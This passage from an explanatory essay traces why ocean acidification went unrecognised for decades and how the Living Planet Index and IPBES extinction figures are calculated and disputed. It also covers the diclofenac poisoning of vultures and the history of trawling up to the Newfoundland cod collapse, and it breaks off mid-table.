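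Andrew Dickson, an authority on measuring seawater chemistry, raised this episode when he reviewed Brewer's history before publication. In *Comments on "A short history of ocean acidification science"*, he judged both 1973 papers flawed and wondered whether they were neglected because no ocean scientist had written them. He also asked why the papers of the period disagreed so much over what Brewer had called "quite simple calculations". The constants used in those calculations were in dispute. Brewer replied that chemists were then arguing intensely about which methods and data to trust, and that people did not understand how fast emissions would grow.

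Whitfield's forecast held up for some time. Nobody documented serious damage from acidified water until oyster larvae began dying at the Whiskey Creek hatchery more than 30 years later. He had much less reason to be reassuring about animals, because biologists had barely tested how corals or shellfish respond to a moderate decline in carbonate. The argument over whether carbonate would collapse ended without anyone doing the experiments that could have shown whether a smaller decline mattered.

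### From the 1976 meeting to the Royal Society

In 1976, American science administrators deciding which research to fund convened a large meeting on the fate of fossil carbon dioxide in the oceans. Most of its 36 papers dealt with how far carbonate sediments on the seabed would eventually neutralise the added acid. According to Brewer, one speaker explained how extra carbon dioxide affects lettuce in Dutch greenhouses, but nobody discussed its direct effects on marine life or coral reefs.

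A year later the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti proposed capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and piping it into the deep current that flows out of the Mediterranean. He reasoned that most of the gas would end up in the sea anyway, so engineers might as well send it there directly and avoid warming the climate. He did not consider the effects on seawater or marine life.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report in 1990. In its best-known scenario, carbon dioxide reached about 850 parts per million by 2100, roughly three times the pre-industrial level. The report reviewed at length how carbon dioxide affects plants on land, but its section on marine ecosystems did not mention pH. The second report, in 1995, also omitted acidification from its section on how marine life would respond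 to environmental change.

In 1997 Brewer calculated from the IPCC's scenario that by 2100 the pH of surface water would fall by 0.4 and its carbonate by about 55%. In that scenario carbon dioxide triples and bicarbonate rises by about a sixth, so the formula at the start of this section gives a 2.6-fold increase in hydrogen ions, which is the same fall in pH. By Brewer's account, other scientists at first ignored the result.

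That same year President Clinton's science advisers recommended research on storing carbon dioxide on the sea floor as a solid compound with water. In April 1998 Brewer's team tested the idea by lowering a beaker to 3,650 metres and filling it with about two litres of liquid carbon dioxide. Pictures of the experiment attracted far more attention than his projection had. Brewer records one reaction: "My God, you could change the pH of the ocean!" By then the sea was absorbing about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air every hour.

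Biologists and geologists were meanwhile coming to the subject through their work on coral reefs. In the early 1990s Bradley Opdyke, then at the University of Michigan, compared how fast limestone had built up over the past 12,000 years with the chemistry of the sea, and found that the rate depended strongly on carbonate. Leading journals turned his paper down before the *American Journal of Science* accepted it, according to *From carbon dioxide sink to acid bath* (2009), a newspaper article republished by the OA-ICC, an international centre for acidification research.

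Those journals may have had respectable reasons. In 1992 Stephen Smith and Robert Buddemeier had calculated that even with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, the water around corals would have an aragonite saturation state (Ω) of 2.4. Pilson explains that this suggested the situation might not be serious, since bare aragonite dissolves only when Ω is below 1. The mistake was to assume that corals need no more carbonate than it takes to keep bare aragonite from dissolving.

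Experiments exposed the mistake. Jean-Pierre Gattuso and colleagues reported in 1998 that corals build their skeletons more slowly as saturation falls, even when it is far above 1. In OA-ICC's *As field matures, ocean acidification scientists face new challenges* (2012), Gattuso recalled that few scientists were interested and that he spent four years on the paper without worrying that a rival would publish first.

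In 1999 Joan Kleypas and colleagues warned in *Science* that changing seawater chemistry could threaten reefs by the middle of the twenty-first century, and newspapers took up the story. In 2000 Chris Langdon and colleagues published results from the artificial reef inside Biosphere 2, a sealed research complex in Arizona. They varied the chemistry of the whole tank and found that the reef's growth closely followed the concentrations of calcium and carbonate. From this they projected that reef growth would decline by 40% between 1880 and 2065. Ulf Riebesell and colleagues reported that same year that acidified water also reduced shell-building in some plankton.

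The phrase "ocean acidification" first appeared in the scientific literature in 2001, according to the online magazine Earthzine, and became common after Ken Caldeira and Michael Wickett published a paper in *Nature* in 2003. They calculated that burning fossil fuels could change the sea's pH more over the next few centuries than anything in the past 300 million years, except perhaps rare catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Scientists had known the chemistry for decades, but the comparison showed people how unusual the change would be.

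Researchers published only about 20 papers on acidification in 2004, when 125 researchers met in Paris for the first big conference on the subject. In a 2005 report that brought acidification to the attention of governments, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that cutting carbon dioxide emissions was the only practical way to limit it. By 2012 journals were expecting more than 300 papers a year on acidification.

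### Why it took so long

One explanation is that scientists saw the sea's uptake of carbon dioxide as a benefit, because it slows global warming. Brewer believes this view dominated for most of the century, and Marchetti's pipeline and the 1997 recommendation to President Clinton both support his claim. The view also helps to explain what research administrators funded. They wanted to know where the carbon dioxide went, and its absorption by the sea seemed like good news.

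Poor measurements also contributed to the delay. In 1969 eight scientists tested their methods at a single station off San Diego, measuring four related properties of the same water to see whether the results agreed. Their figures for total dissolved carbon dioxide differed by more than 70 micromoles per kilogram. Judging by the uptake rates that Pilson gives, surface water had by then gained only about 30 to 40 micromoles per kilogram since pre-industrial times, so the disagreement was about twice the change they would have needed to detect.

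Measurements of pH were no better. Soviet scientists mapped the pH of the major oceans in the 1960s, but drew their contours at intervals of 0.1, as much as the pH of surface water would fall over the industrial era up to 2000. Keeling argued that the usual method was "scarcely capable of detecting the small changes in pH" that mattered, and urged his colleagues to measure dissolved carbon dioxide instead. He was right about the instruments, and because of his reputation, oceanographers avoided measuring pH for decades. In 1989, Robert Byrne and a colleague finally demonstrated a dye-based method precise to 0.001, fine enough to track a decline of less than 0.002 a year.

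Bad instruments explain why nobody observed acidification, but they are a weaker excuse for not predicting it. Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Oceanographers could likewise have calculated pH from their carbon dioxide figures, as Brewer eventually did. Uncertainty in the constants would have affected the size of the calculated change far more than its direction.

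Brewer's more surprising explanation is that specialists thought the fall in pH "so self-evident that it need not be stated". He was there, and he and his colleagues may well have seen it that way. But only the direction of the change can have been self-evident. Chemists were arguing in print about its size in 1974, and in 1992 a careful review suggested that the effect on corals might be too small to worry about.

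The separation of chemists from biologists explains more of the delay than any of these factors. Biologists had been studying how acidity affects sea animals since the 1920s. In 1922 Edwin Powers sealed fish in jars of seawater at different pH to see how well they extracted oxygen, and in 1929 Alfred Redfield and Robert Goodkind measured how much carbon dioxide a squid can survive. These experimenters used suffocating conditions because they wanted to understand breathing. Chemists knew that the acidity of the whole ocean was changing slightly but did not test how slight changes affect animals. Scientists recognised the problem within a few years of reef biologists and geochemists starting to publish together.

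The fall in pH was a case of institutional ignorance, because some people knew about it but those who wrote about marine life apparently did not. The sensitivity of corals and shellfish was closer to societal ignorance until the late 1990s, because hardly anyone had studied it. Only experiments could have revealed that sensitivity, and nobody had much reason to pay for them while those writers were unaware that pH was falling.

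### Whether an earlier warning would have changed emissions

Even if the 1965 advisers had added a paragraph on seawater, it might not have led to cuts in fossil fuel use. They told the president that burning fossil fuels amounted to a vast geophysical experiment and might change the climate noticeably by 2000, but they did not suggest burning less fuel. The remedies they discussed in the appendix's conclusions were ways of altering the climate deliberately, such as scattering reflective particles over the sea at a cost of about $500 million a year.

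Politicians heard about warming repeatedly over the next five years. In *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I*, Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues (2023) trace the warnings through the White House, federal agencies and Congress. In July 1970 an aide to President Nixon called the problem "particularly hairy", and that September Senator Edmund Muskie told colleagues that uncontrolled air pollution threatened "irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown to about two and a half times their 1970 level.

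Even advisers who took the danger seriously expected fossil fuel use to keep growing. The National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977) forecast that the world would probably double its use by 2000, even if it vigorously pursued costlier alternatives. Emissions grew by less than half over that period, but much more because of expensive oil and slower economic growth than because of concern about the climate.

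The oil industry had made its own forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared projections that the company's scientists recorded or published between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they predicted warming of 0.2 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government scientists.

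From 1979 to 1982, Exxon ran instruments aboard a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water and find out how much the ocean was absorbing. A graph in an internal Exxon document from 1982 shows atmospheric carbon dioxide reaching about 415 parts per million around 2020, almost exactly what happened. That concentration implies a fall in seawater pH of about 0.14 since pre-industrial times, close to current estimates.

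In public, Exxon stressed doubt. Its chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company denies that it misled people and says those who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

The comparison by Supran and colleagues is good evidence that Exxon's public statements contradicted what its own scientists expected. Governments had equally good forecasts from other scientists and did little with them, so the comparison does not show that the company kept a unique secret. It is hard to measure how much the industry's campaign delayed action, because energy was cheap and every country had its own reasons to keep burning fuel.

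Acidification might have been harder to dispute than warming. *The societal challenge of ocean acidification* (2010) describes it as "inherently more predictable" than changes in temperature or rainfall, because it follows directly from adding carbon dioxide to seawater. In 1965 Revelle's group said it could not usefully predict carbon dioxide's effect on climate, but it could calculate a change in pH in two sentences. Some of the easy remedies for warming also do not address acidification, since reflective particles may cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the water.

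A warning in 1965 could have included only the predicted change in pH, with no evidence that it would harm anything. Governments that were unmoved by the prospect of a changed climate are unlikely to have restricted coal and oil to protect corals and plankton. A warning would more likely have led to earlier research. Regular measurements of the sea's chemistry at Bermuda and Hawaii began only in the late 1980s, and experiments on corals could have started two decades earlier than they did. The staff at Whiskey Creek might then have checked the water's carbonate before spending months fighting a bacterium.

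### What the law now requires

No treaty deals specifically with ocean acidification, but two international courts have recently found that existing law covers its cause. A group of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what countries must do about greenhouse gases that warm and acidify the sea. On 21 May 2024, the tribunal held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines such pollution as substances or energy that people introduce into the sea, directly or indirectly, with harmful effects.

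States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control these emissions. The tribunal called this a duty of "due diligence", meaning that a state must make a serious effort but need not guarantee the result. It set a stringent standard because the harm could be serious and irreversible, and it applied the precautionary approach. It also held that complying with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, does not necessarily meet a state's obligations under the convention.

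The International Court of Justice went further on 23 July 2025, in an opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court agreed that greenhouse gas emissions can count as marine pollution. It also found that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, gives all states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails in this duty, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production without due care, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation to those it injures. The injured state would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the damage, which is difficult when every country has contributed to the same change in the ocean.

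Both opinions are advisory, so neither court can enforce them, although lawyers can rely on them in later cases. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention.

The institutions that would have to apply these duties are poorly prepared for acidification. *Global Governance Failing on Ocean Acidification and Food Security* (Marine Technology News, 2026) describes a study in which Annika Frosch of University College London and her colleagues mapped the relevant international bodies and agreements. They found that neither the UN's climate convention nor the Paris Agreement names acidification, and that both address it only indirectly, by seeking to limit carbon dioxide. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which works on fisheries, has no explicit mandate for acidification and tends to list it among other climate stresses.

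Because of this omission, a country can set its climate target in terms of all greenhouse gases together and meet part of it by cutting methane, which slows warming but has very little effect on the sea's pH. The UN's 2015 Sustainable Development Goals include a target on acidification, but they are not binding. Frosch and colleagues want the climate convention to set up a body dedicated to acidification, and countries to include monitoring and adaptation in their national climate plans. Fiji and the Solomon Islands already include acidification in their climate strategies and fisheries management plans.

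## Biodiversity loss and the technologies behind it

Unlike ocean acidification, biodiversity loss has no single main cause and cannot be tracked with a single number. Ecologists count extinctions, estimate how many species are threatened and follow the sizes of animal populations, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same decades.

### Extinctions and threatened species

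Biologists declare a species extinct only after searching its whole range without finding it. This can take decades, and hardly anyone attempts it for a beetle. That is why they have recorded fewer than 900 extinctions since 1500, as Andy Purvis explains in *A million threatened species?*

Mammals and birds give a better idea of the rate, because people watch them closely. About 1.5% of their species have died out since 1500, or roughly 29 per million species per year. Purvis writes that without human interference, half of all species would take at least a million years to disappear, which implies a background rate of no more than 0.7 per million per year. On these figures, mammals and birds have been dying out at least 40 times faster than the background rate. The conservation organisation WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the present rate for species in general at 100 times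 the background rate or more. The multiple is uncertain, partly because palaeontologists have to estimate the background rate from fossils.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps a Red List that rates species by how close they are to extinction. By October 2025 it had assessed about 172,600 species and listed about 48,600 as threatened. Most species are not on the list, so any global total of threatened species is an extrapolation.

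The best-known one comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, which estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant species were threatened. Purvis, who worked on the estimate, sets out the steps in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*. The panel assumed that there are 8.1 million species of animals and plants, 5.5 million of them insects. About 25% of species in well-assessed groups are threatened, but the sparse data on insects suggested 10–15%, so the panel used 10% for them:

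5.5 million insects × 10% = 550,000

2.6 million other species × 25% = 650,000

The sum is 1.2 million, which the panel rounded to one million because the inputs were rough. Critics objected that scientists have named only about 1.7 million species. But unnamed species can be threatened too, and they tend to live in smaller areas, which makes them more vulnerable.

The total number of species is a bigger source of uncertainty. Most recent estimates range from 5 to 20 million, and the same percentages would give 0.7 to 3 million threatened species. The percentage for insects may also be too low. In 2023 Axel Hochkirch and colleagues reported that 24% of the European invertebrate species they examined were threatened. If that held for insects worldwide, the total number of threatened species would be about two million. One million is a reasonable and probably cautious estimate, but it could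 easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why a 73% average decline is not a 73% loss

The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with WWF, tracks the sizes of vertebrate populations. The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species and reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Newspapers misread earlier editions as showing that 60% or 68% of the world's wildlife had been lost.

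Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022), updated in October 2026, explains the mistake with two populations of black rhino:

| Population | 1980 | 2017 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 3,795 | 160 | 0.042 |
| Botswana | 30 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Both together | 3,825 | 210 | 0.055 |

The two countries together lost 95% of their rhinos. The index uses the geometric mean, which for two populations means multiplying the ratios and taking the square root:

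√(0.042 × 1.67) ≈ 0.26

That is an average decline of 74%. If the large population instead grew by two-thirds and the small one shrank by 96%, the average decline would still be 74%, but the number of rhinos would rise from 3,825 to about 6,326, an increase of 65%. The index gives a herd of 30 the same weight as a herd of 3,795, so it cannot show how many animals are left.

A geometric mean suits population data because populations grow and shrink by multiplication, and this kind of average treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite. It also keeps a few very large populations from dominating the result.

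### How far to trust the index

The full calculation takes the ratio of each year's population to the previous year's. It averages these ratios over the populations of a species, then over species, animal groups and regions, giving more weight to groups and regions with more species. Multiplying the yearly averages together gives the index. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) argues that several steps exaggerate the decline.

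One problem is that a count of zero makes a ratio meaningless. ZSL handles this by adding 1% of a population's average size to every count in its series. The critics object that the 1% is arbitrary, and that zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the start because few studies begin where the animals are absent. When they left the zeros out, the index ended at 52% of its 1970 level instead of 33%.

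Populations with only a few counts can also make the index show a decline where there is none. Suppose two surveys each follow a stable group of three animals. One counts three and then five, and the other counts three and then one. The errors cancel out, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is 0.75, so the index falls by 25%.

The critics also found that a few early records could dominate a region's index. From 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia. Including those four records changed the region's index from a 72% rise to a 17% fall. ZSL has since dropped the vipers from the global index.

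The index's managers replied in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, by McRae, Marconi and colleagues. They showed that the critics' changes would discard 79% of the land populations from Central and South America but only about 20% of those from North America, Europe and northern Asia, leaving an index that mostly describes places where wildlife has recently fared better. They also restarted the index in 1980, 1990 and 2000 and found an average decline of 2.5–2.8% a year each time, so poor data from the 1970s cannot explain the decline.

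Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova respond in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion* that ZSL's choices about zeros, sparse data and weighting all lower the index. They concede that nobody can say whether the real decline is smaller than the index shows, because the true trend is unknown.

Researchers also disagree about how widespread the declines are. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) removed the 354 fastest-declining of 14,700 populations, and the overall trend changed from a fall of more than 50% to a slight rise. Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, called it lopsided to remove only declining populations. When they removed equal numbers of the fastest-declining and fastest-growing populations, about 3% of the total, the decline changed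 only from 67% to 65%.

Leung's team then simulated 10,000 populations. Most were stable, and a few more had extreme declines than extreme increases. Removing the most extreme declines and increases barely changed the average here either, so Murali's test cannot show that most populations are shrinking. About half of the populations in the 2026 index are stable or growing.

In *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022) warn that small, steady losses are easy to miss in noisy yearly data. They cite a survey that found 29% fewer birds in North America after 48 years, a decline of only about 0.7% a year. Unlike the index, that survey estimated the share of animals lost.

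In ZSL's own tests for 2026, which Our World in Data summarises, dropping the most extreme 10% of populations reduces the decline from 73% to 64%, and dropping those with less than ten years of data reduces it to 40%. The index is good evidence that many monitored populations have collapsed, but the size of the average decline depends heavily on short and patchy records.

### What is driving the losses

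The 2019 IPBES assessment ranked the direct causes of biodiversity loss by their effect since 1970. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use, chiefly the spread of farming, had the largest effect, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and logging. At sea, exploitation, mainly fishing, had the largest effect, followed by changes in the use of coasts and the seabed. Climate change, pollution and invasive species made up the rest. In 2022, Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues also ranked land use and exploitation highest worldwide, but ranked climate change second at sea.

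Later IPBES reports deal more with why the losses continue. One from December 2024, on the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate, found that its indicators of biodiversity had declined by 2–6% per decade over the past 30 to 50 years. Another, approved the same month, estimated that delaying action by a decade would double the cost of that action. A February 2026 report on business put public and private spending that directly harms nature at about $7.3 trillion in 2023, compared with $220 billion for conserving and restoring it. With these incentives, companies can have little reason to stop even when they know a good deal about the damage.

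The UN's third World Ocean Assessment, released on 8 June 2026, reports further pressures at sea. According to Marine Technology News' *World Ocean Assessment Report Highlights Changing Chemistry* (2026), waters very low in oxygen have spread by 4.5 million square kilometres in 50 years, partly because of nutrient runoff from land. Microplastics affect more than 4,000 marine species. The article also says 52.1 million tonnes of plastic waste enter the ocean each year, but this is probably an error, since it matches a 2024 estimate of the plastic released into the whole environment, on land and at sea. Real-time monitoring still covers temperature and other physical conditions much better than living things.

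### Many causes and a moving baseline

Tractors, chainsaws, synthetic fertiliser, dams, refrigerated ships, trawlers and insecticides all contributed to biodiversity loss, so nobody could have alerted people to the whole danger through a single discovery, as Molina and Rowland did with CFCs. Most of these technologies also fed people or made them richer. A regulator who looked at one dam or one cleared field might reasonably have judged its effect on wildlife to be small, and nobody was responsible for adding up the effects of thousands of them.

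The damage is also local. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so one observatory in Hawaii can track its rise, but a frog that lives in one valley can disappear without anyone recording the loss. Species often outlast the habitat they need, so an assessment of a new plantation a few years after the clearing would find many of them still alive. IPBES estimated in 2019 that half a million land species no longer had enough habitat to survive in the long run, though restoring it could still save them.

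Slow losses are harder still to notice when people forget what was there before. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later declines from there. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks, so a large loss over a century looks like several modest ones.

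Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been abundant but were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. This suggests that the young were more unaware of the decline than ignoring it.

The Living Planet Index uses 1970 as its baseline because few older records exist, but Loreau and colleagues point out that Europe and North America had lost much of their native wildlife centuries or millennia earlier. A population that is stable in the index may be what remains of a much larger one.

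### Diclofenac and the vultures

Researchers can sometimes trace a loss to one product. Vultures used to dispose of most dead cattle in India, where many people do not eat beef. In the 1990s, vulture numbers fell by as much as 95–99%, according to Stanford Health Policy's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*.

Many scientists suspected that a virus was killing the vultures. Lindsay Oaks, an American veterinary scientist, and his colleagues examined dead vultures in Pakistan and found that most had died of kidney failure, which left their organs coated with uric acid. Tests for infections, pesticides and heavy metals did not explain the kidney failure. The team then asked local vets and drug sellers which livestock medicines could damage kidneys, and found diclofenac, a common human painkiller that farmers had begun giving to cattle.

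In a 2004 paper in *Nature*, Lindsay Oaks and colleagues reported finding the painkiller diclofenac in all 25 of the vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes. They also fed captive vultures meat from treated animals, and some of them developed the same disease. Rhys Green and colleagues calculated that year that the vulture population would collapse even if fewer than one carcass in a hundred held a lethal dose, because vultures feed in flocks and breed slowly.

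India, Pakistan and Nepal banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, two years after it was linked to vulture deaths. That was quick compared with the response to acid rain or carbon dioxide. The evidence pointed to one drug, and researchers had found a substitute, meloxicam, that vultures tolerate. Enforcement has been weak. India has since banned other painkillers that poison vultures, but Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reports that undercover checks still find the banned drugs widely available in pharmacies. Vulture numbers in India remain very low.

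The economists Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimated how the loss of vultures affected human death rates in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*. They compared death rates in districts whose habitat had suited vultures with those in other districts, before and after diclofenac's patent expired and cheap versions reached farmers. Between 2000 and 2005, death rates in the vulture districts rose by 4.2%, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year, according to The Week's summary in *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million deaths*.

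The study also found more stray dogs, higher sales of rabies vaccine and dirtier water in the same districts, as one would expect if carcasses were rotting in the open. These findings make the evidence that people died fairly strong, although something else could have changed in those districts at the same time. The exact number of deaths is less certain. Frank and Sudarshan put the damage at $69.4 billion a year, or about $665,000 per death, so the total depends on how one values a life.

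Nobody seems to have published a warning before the birds began to die. Some of the danger was foreseeable, since everyone knew that vultures ate dead cattle and doctors knew that drugs of this kind could harm kidneys. A regulator could have asked whether treated carcasses would harm scavengers. But even a careful test might have missed the danger, because bird species differ widely in their sensitivity to the drug. Later experiments showed that turkey vultures, an American species, tolerate more than a hundred times the dose that kills the Asian species.

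Spain, home to most of Europe's vultures, did not have that excuse when it authorised diclofenac for livestock in 2013, nine years after Oaks and his colleagues published their findings. In 2020 a young cinereous vulture died of diclofenac poisoning in Catalonia, the first confirmed case in Europe.

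## Trawling and the collapse of the Newfoundland cod

IPBES ranks fishing as the largest direct cause of biodiversity loss at sea. People warned about its effects in writing centuries before anyone could estimate how many fish there were. In one of the earliest warnings, people in Essex petitioned Edward III to stop some of their neighbours from dragging a new kind of fishing net along the bottom of creeks and harbours. Historians usually date the petition to 1376 because the English year then began in March, but the Parliament that received it met in January 1377 by modern dating.

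The petitioners called the net a "wondyrchoun". It was about 18 feet long, with a ten-foot beam to hold its mouth open and stones to weigh down its lower edge. They complained that the mesh was so fine that not even the smallest fish could escape, and that the fishermen caught more young fish than they could use and fed them to pigs. They also said the heavy iron scraped away the living "slime" on the bottom and the spawn of oysters and mussels, on which bigger fish fed. The Crown appointed a commission of local notables to investigate, but no record of its conclusions survives.

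Modern measurements support the complaint that trawling damages the seabed. In 2017 Jan Hiddink and colleagues estimated that one pass of an otter trawl, the most common modern type, removes about 6% of the life on the seabed.

Charles I's officials tried much harder to suppress trawling. In 1633 they ordered 44 nets burnt in public at Rochester. Two years later, 500 fishermen from Barking asked the Admiralty either to let them trawl or to stop everybody else, since other ports were still doing it. Any port that gave up trawling left more fish for its rivals. An officer went to Barking and seized 36 trawls. The king banned trawling nationwide that December, but the records of enforcement stop in the 1640s.

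### Huxley's condition

By the 1860s railways were carrying fresh fish to the cities, trawling was growing fast, and fishermen who used hooks and lines were complaining about it. In June 1863 the House of Commons asked for a Royal Commission on sea fisheries. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the stated aim was to increase the supply of "a favourite and nutritious article of food". Hansard also records that no complete statistics of fish consumption existed. The commissioners, who included the zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley, recommended in 1866 that Parliament repeal the laws restricting fishing in the open sea. Parliament repealed most of them two years later.

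Many witnesses had told the commissioners that fish were becoming scarce. Scientific American's *Fishermen Report on Catches from Beyond the Grave* describes how Ruth Thurstan and her colleagues at the University of York re-examined evidence from this commission and another in the 1880s, converting every statement about quantities into a relative change. According to a version of the article republished by ICSF, which supports fishworkers, witnesses from north-east England reported declines averaging 64% over their careers in catches of whitefish, such as cod and haddock. People with a grievance may exaggerate and memories are unreliable, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the commissioners had no catch records to show that the witnesses were wrong.

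There was good reason to doubt the line fishermen's complaint that trawlers destroyed the spawn of cod and haddock. What they produced as evidence turned out to be various soft sea creatures, and scientists later found that cod and haddock eggs float near the surface. Because the fishermen were wrong about how trawling did its damage, it was easier to dismiss what they said about their catches.

In his *Inaugural Address* at an exhibition in London, Huxley (1883) accepted that people could empty a salmon river or an oyster bed. But he believed that the cod, herring and mackerel fisheries were inexhaustible "in relation to our present modes of fishing". He reasoned that people caught only a tiny share of the fish, and that natural enemies killed so many that fishing could not noticeably raise the death rate.

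He supported the first reason with a calculation about the cod that gather each year off Norway's Lofoten islands. A shoal covering one square mile would hold at least 120 million fish, and all the Norwegian fisheries together caught no more than 80 million in a year. He concluded that people took less than 5% of the cod and herring.

The shoals were a poor basis for an estimate because cod from all over the Barents Sea gather at Lofoten to spawn, so their density there doesn't show how many there are elsewhere. In his second reason, he overlooked the ages at which fish die. Predators kill enormous numbers of eggs and young, but an adult cod has a good chance of surviving from one year to the next, so a fishery that takes a fifth of the adults every year can double their death rate.

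Even so, Huxley's conclusion may have been roughly right for cod fished from sailing boats in the open ocean. He noted in the same speech that Britain had barely begun to use steam for fishing. England and Wales had 3,000 deep-sea sailing trawlers by 1883, according to *Introduction of the Otter Trawl*, and the otter trawl came into commercial use only in the 1890s. The water pushes its two boards apart, so the net's mouth can be much wider than a beam would allow. The fisheries scientist Georg Engelhard calculated in 2009 that a large modern beam trawler can catch about 100 times as many plaice as an 1880s sailing trawler. After these changes, Huxley's first premise, that the catch was insignificant, was no longer true.

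He also thought doubt should count against regulation. He said that every restriction created a new offence for poor men, and that whoever made an unnecessary law deserved a heavier punishment than whoever broke it. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to protect the fish, at a time when nobody was collecting the evidence they would need. In *The Immature Fish Question*, Cunningham quotes the 1880s commission's conclusion that without proper statistics it was "impossible to measure the fluctuations of the fisheries". The Board of Trade then began to collect such statistics.

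Huxley was more far-sighted about remedies. He argued that if a sea fishery did prove exhaustible, closed seasons and size limits could not save it unless the authorities also limited the number of fish caught. He could not imagine how anyone would enforce such a limit on trawlers.

### From 810,000 tonnes to a closed fishery

Europeans had fished for cod off Newfoundland since about 1500. Most of them used hooks, lines and traps, and the inshore fishery worked mainly in summer, when the cod followed their prey to the coast. In winter the fish gathered in deep water far offshore, where ice, storms and distance protected them.

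Factory trawlers ended that protection. The British ship *Fairtry*, launched in 1954, could fillet and freeze its catch on board and stay at sea for weeks. Soviet, Spanish, Portuguese and other fleets soon followed with similar ships and used echo sounders to find the winter shoals. Catches of northern cod, the stock that lives between southern Labrador and the northern Grand Bank, had seldom exceeded 300,000 tonnes a year. They peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). By 1978 they had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

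Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast on 1 January 1977 and excluded most of the foreign ships. It aimed to catch about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, a cautious target for the time. As scientists reported that the cod were recovering, the government raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 tonnes in 1984. An official task force had forecast in 1982 that the quota would reach around 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies bought trawlers and enlarged fish plants, often with public money, so more and more jobs depended on the forecast being right.

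The inshore fishers did not see this recovery. Their catch fell by about a third between 1982 and 1986, and they blamed the Canadian trawlers that were now fishing the winter shoals. Their association hired Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, biologists from Memorial University in Newfoundland. In 1986 the three concluded that the government had overestimated the stock and was allowing too much fishing.

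The government appointed its own review under Lee Alverson, an American fisheries scientist. The review reported in 1987 that the official estimates had been too optimistic but that the stock had grown since 1977. It also suggested that cold water might be keeping cod away from the coast. These findings gave ministers little reason to make deep cuts. They were reasonable given the evidence, and inshore catches did rise again at the end of the decade.

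Early in 1989, government scientists found that fleets had been taking cod at more than twice the intended rate. They calculated that the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to return to that rate. The government set it at 235,000 because cutting it to 125,000 would have closed fish plants in towns with no other employer. In 1990 a second independent panel, under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, confirmed that the stock had been fished far too hard and urged a rapid reduction. The government still set the 1991 quota at 190,000 tonnes.

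On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery and expected it to reopen in two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, in the largest layoff Canada had seen. The federal government spent more than two billion dollars on income support and retraining, and Newfoundland and Labrador lost a tenth of its population between 1991 and 2001.

### Why catch rates misled the scientists

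To judge how many cod there were, the scientists relied partly on how much the trawlers caught per hour. The reasoning is that if boats fish in the same way every year, half as many fish should mean half the catch per hour:

catch per hour = q × size of the stock

Here q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in an hour. The method works only if q stays the same. But when a stock shrinks, the remaining cod may crowd into a smaller area, and skippers fish there. Each hour of trawling then takes a larger share of the stock, so q rises as the stock falls. Better nets and electronics raise q further.

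In an example with invented numbers, a fishing ground consists of 100 equal squares. Trawlers fish only where there are cod, while a research ship samples squares at random. Scientists estimate the stock from the average of the two catch rates, and the government sets the quota at 20% of their estimate.

| Invented example | At first | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
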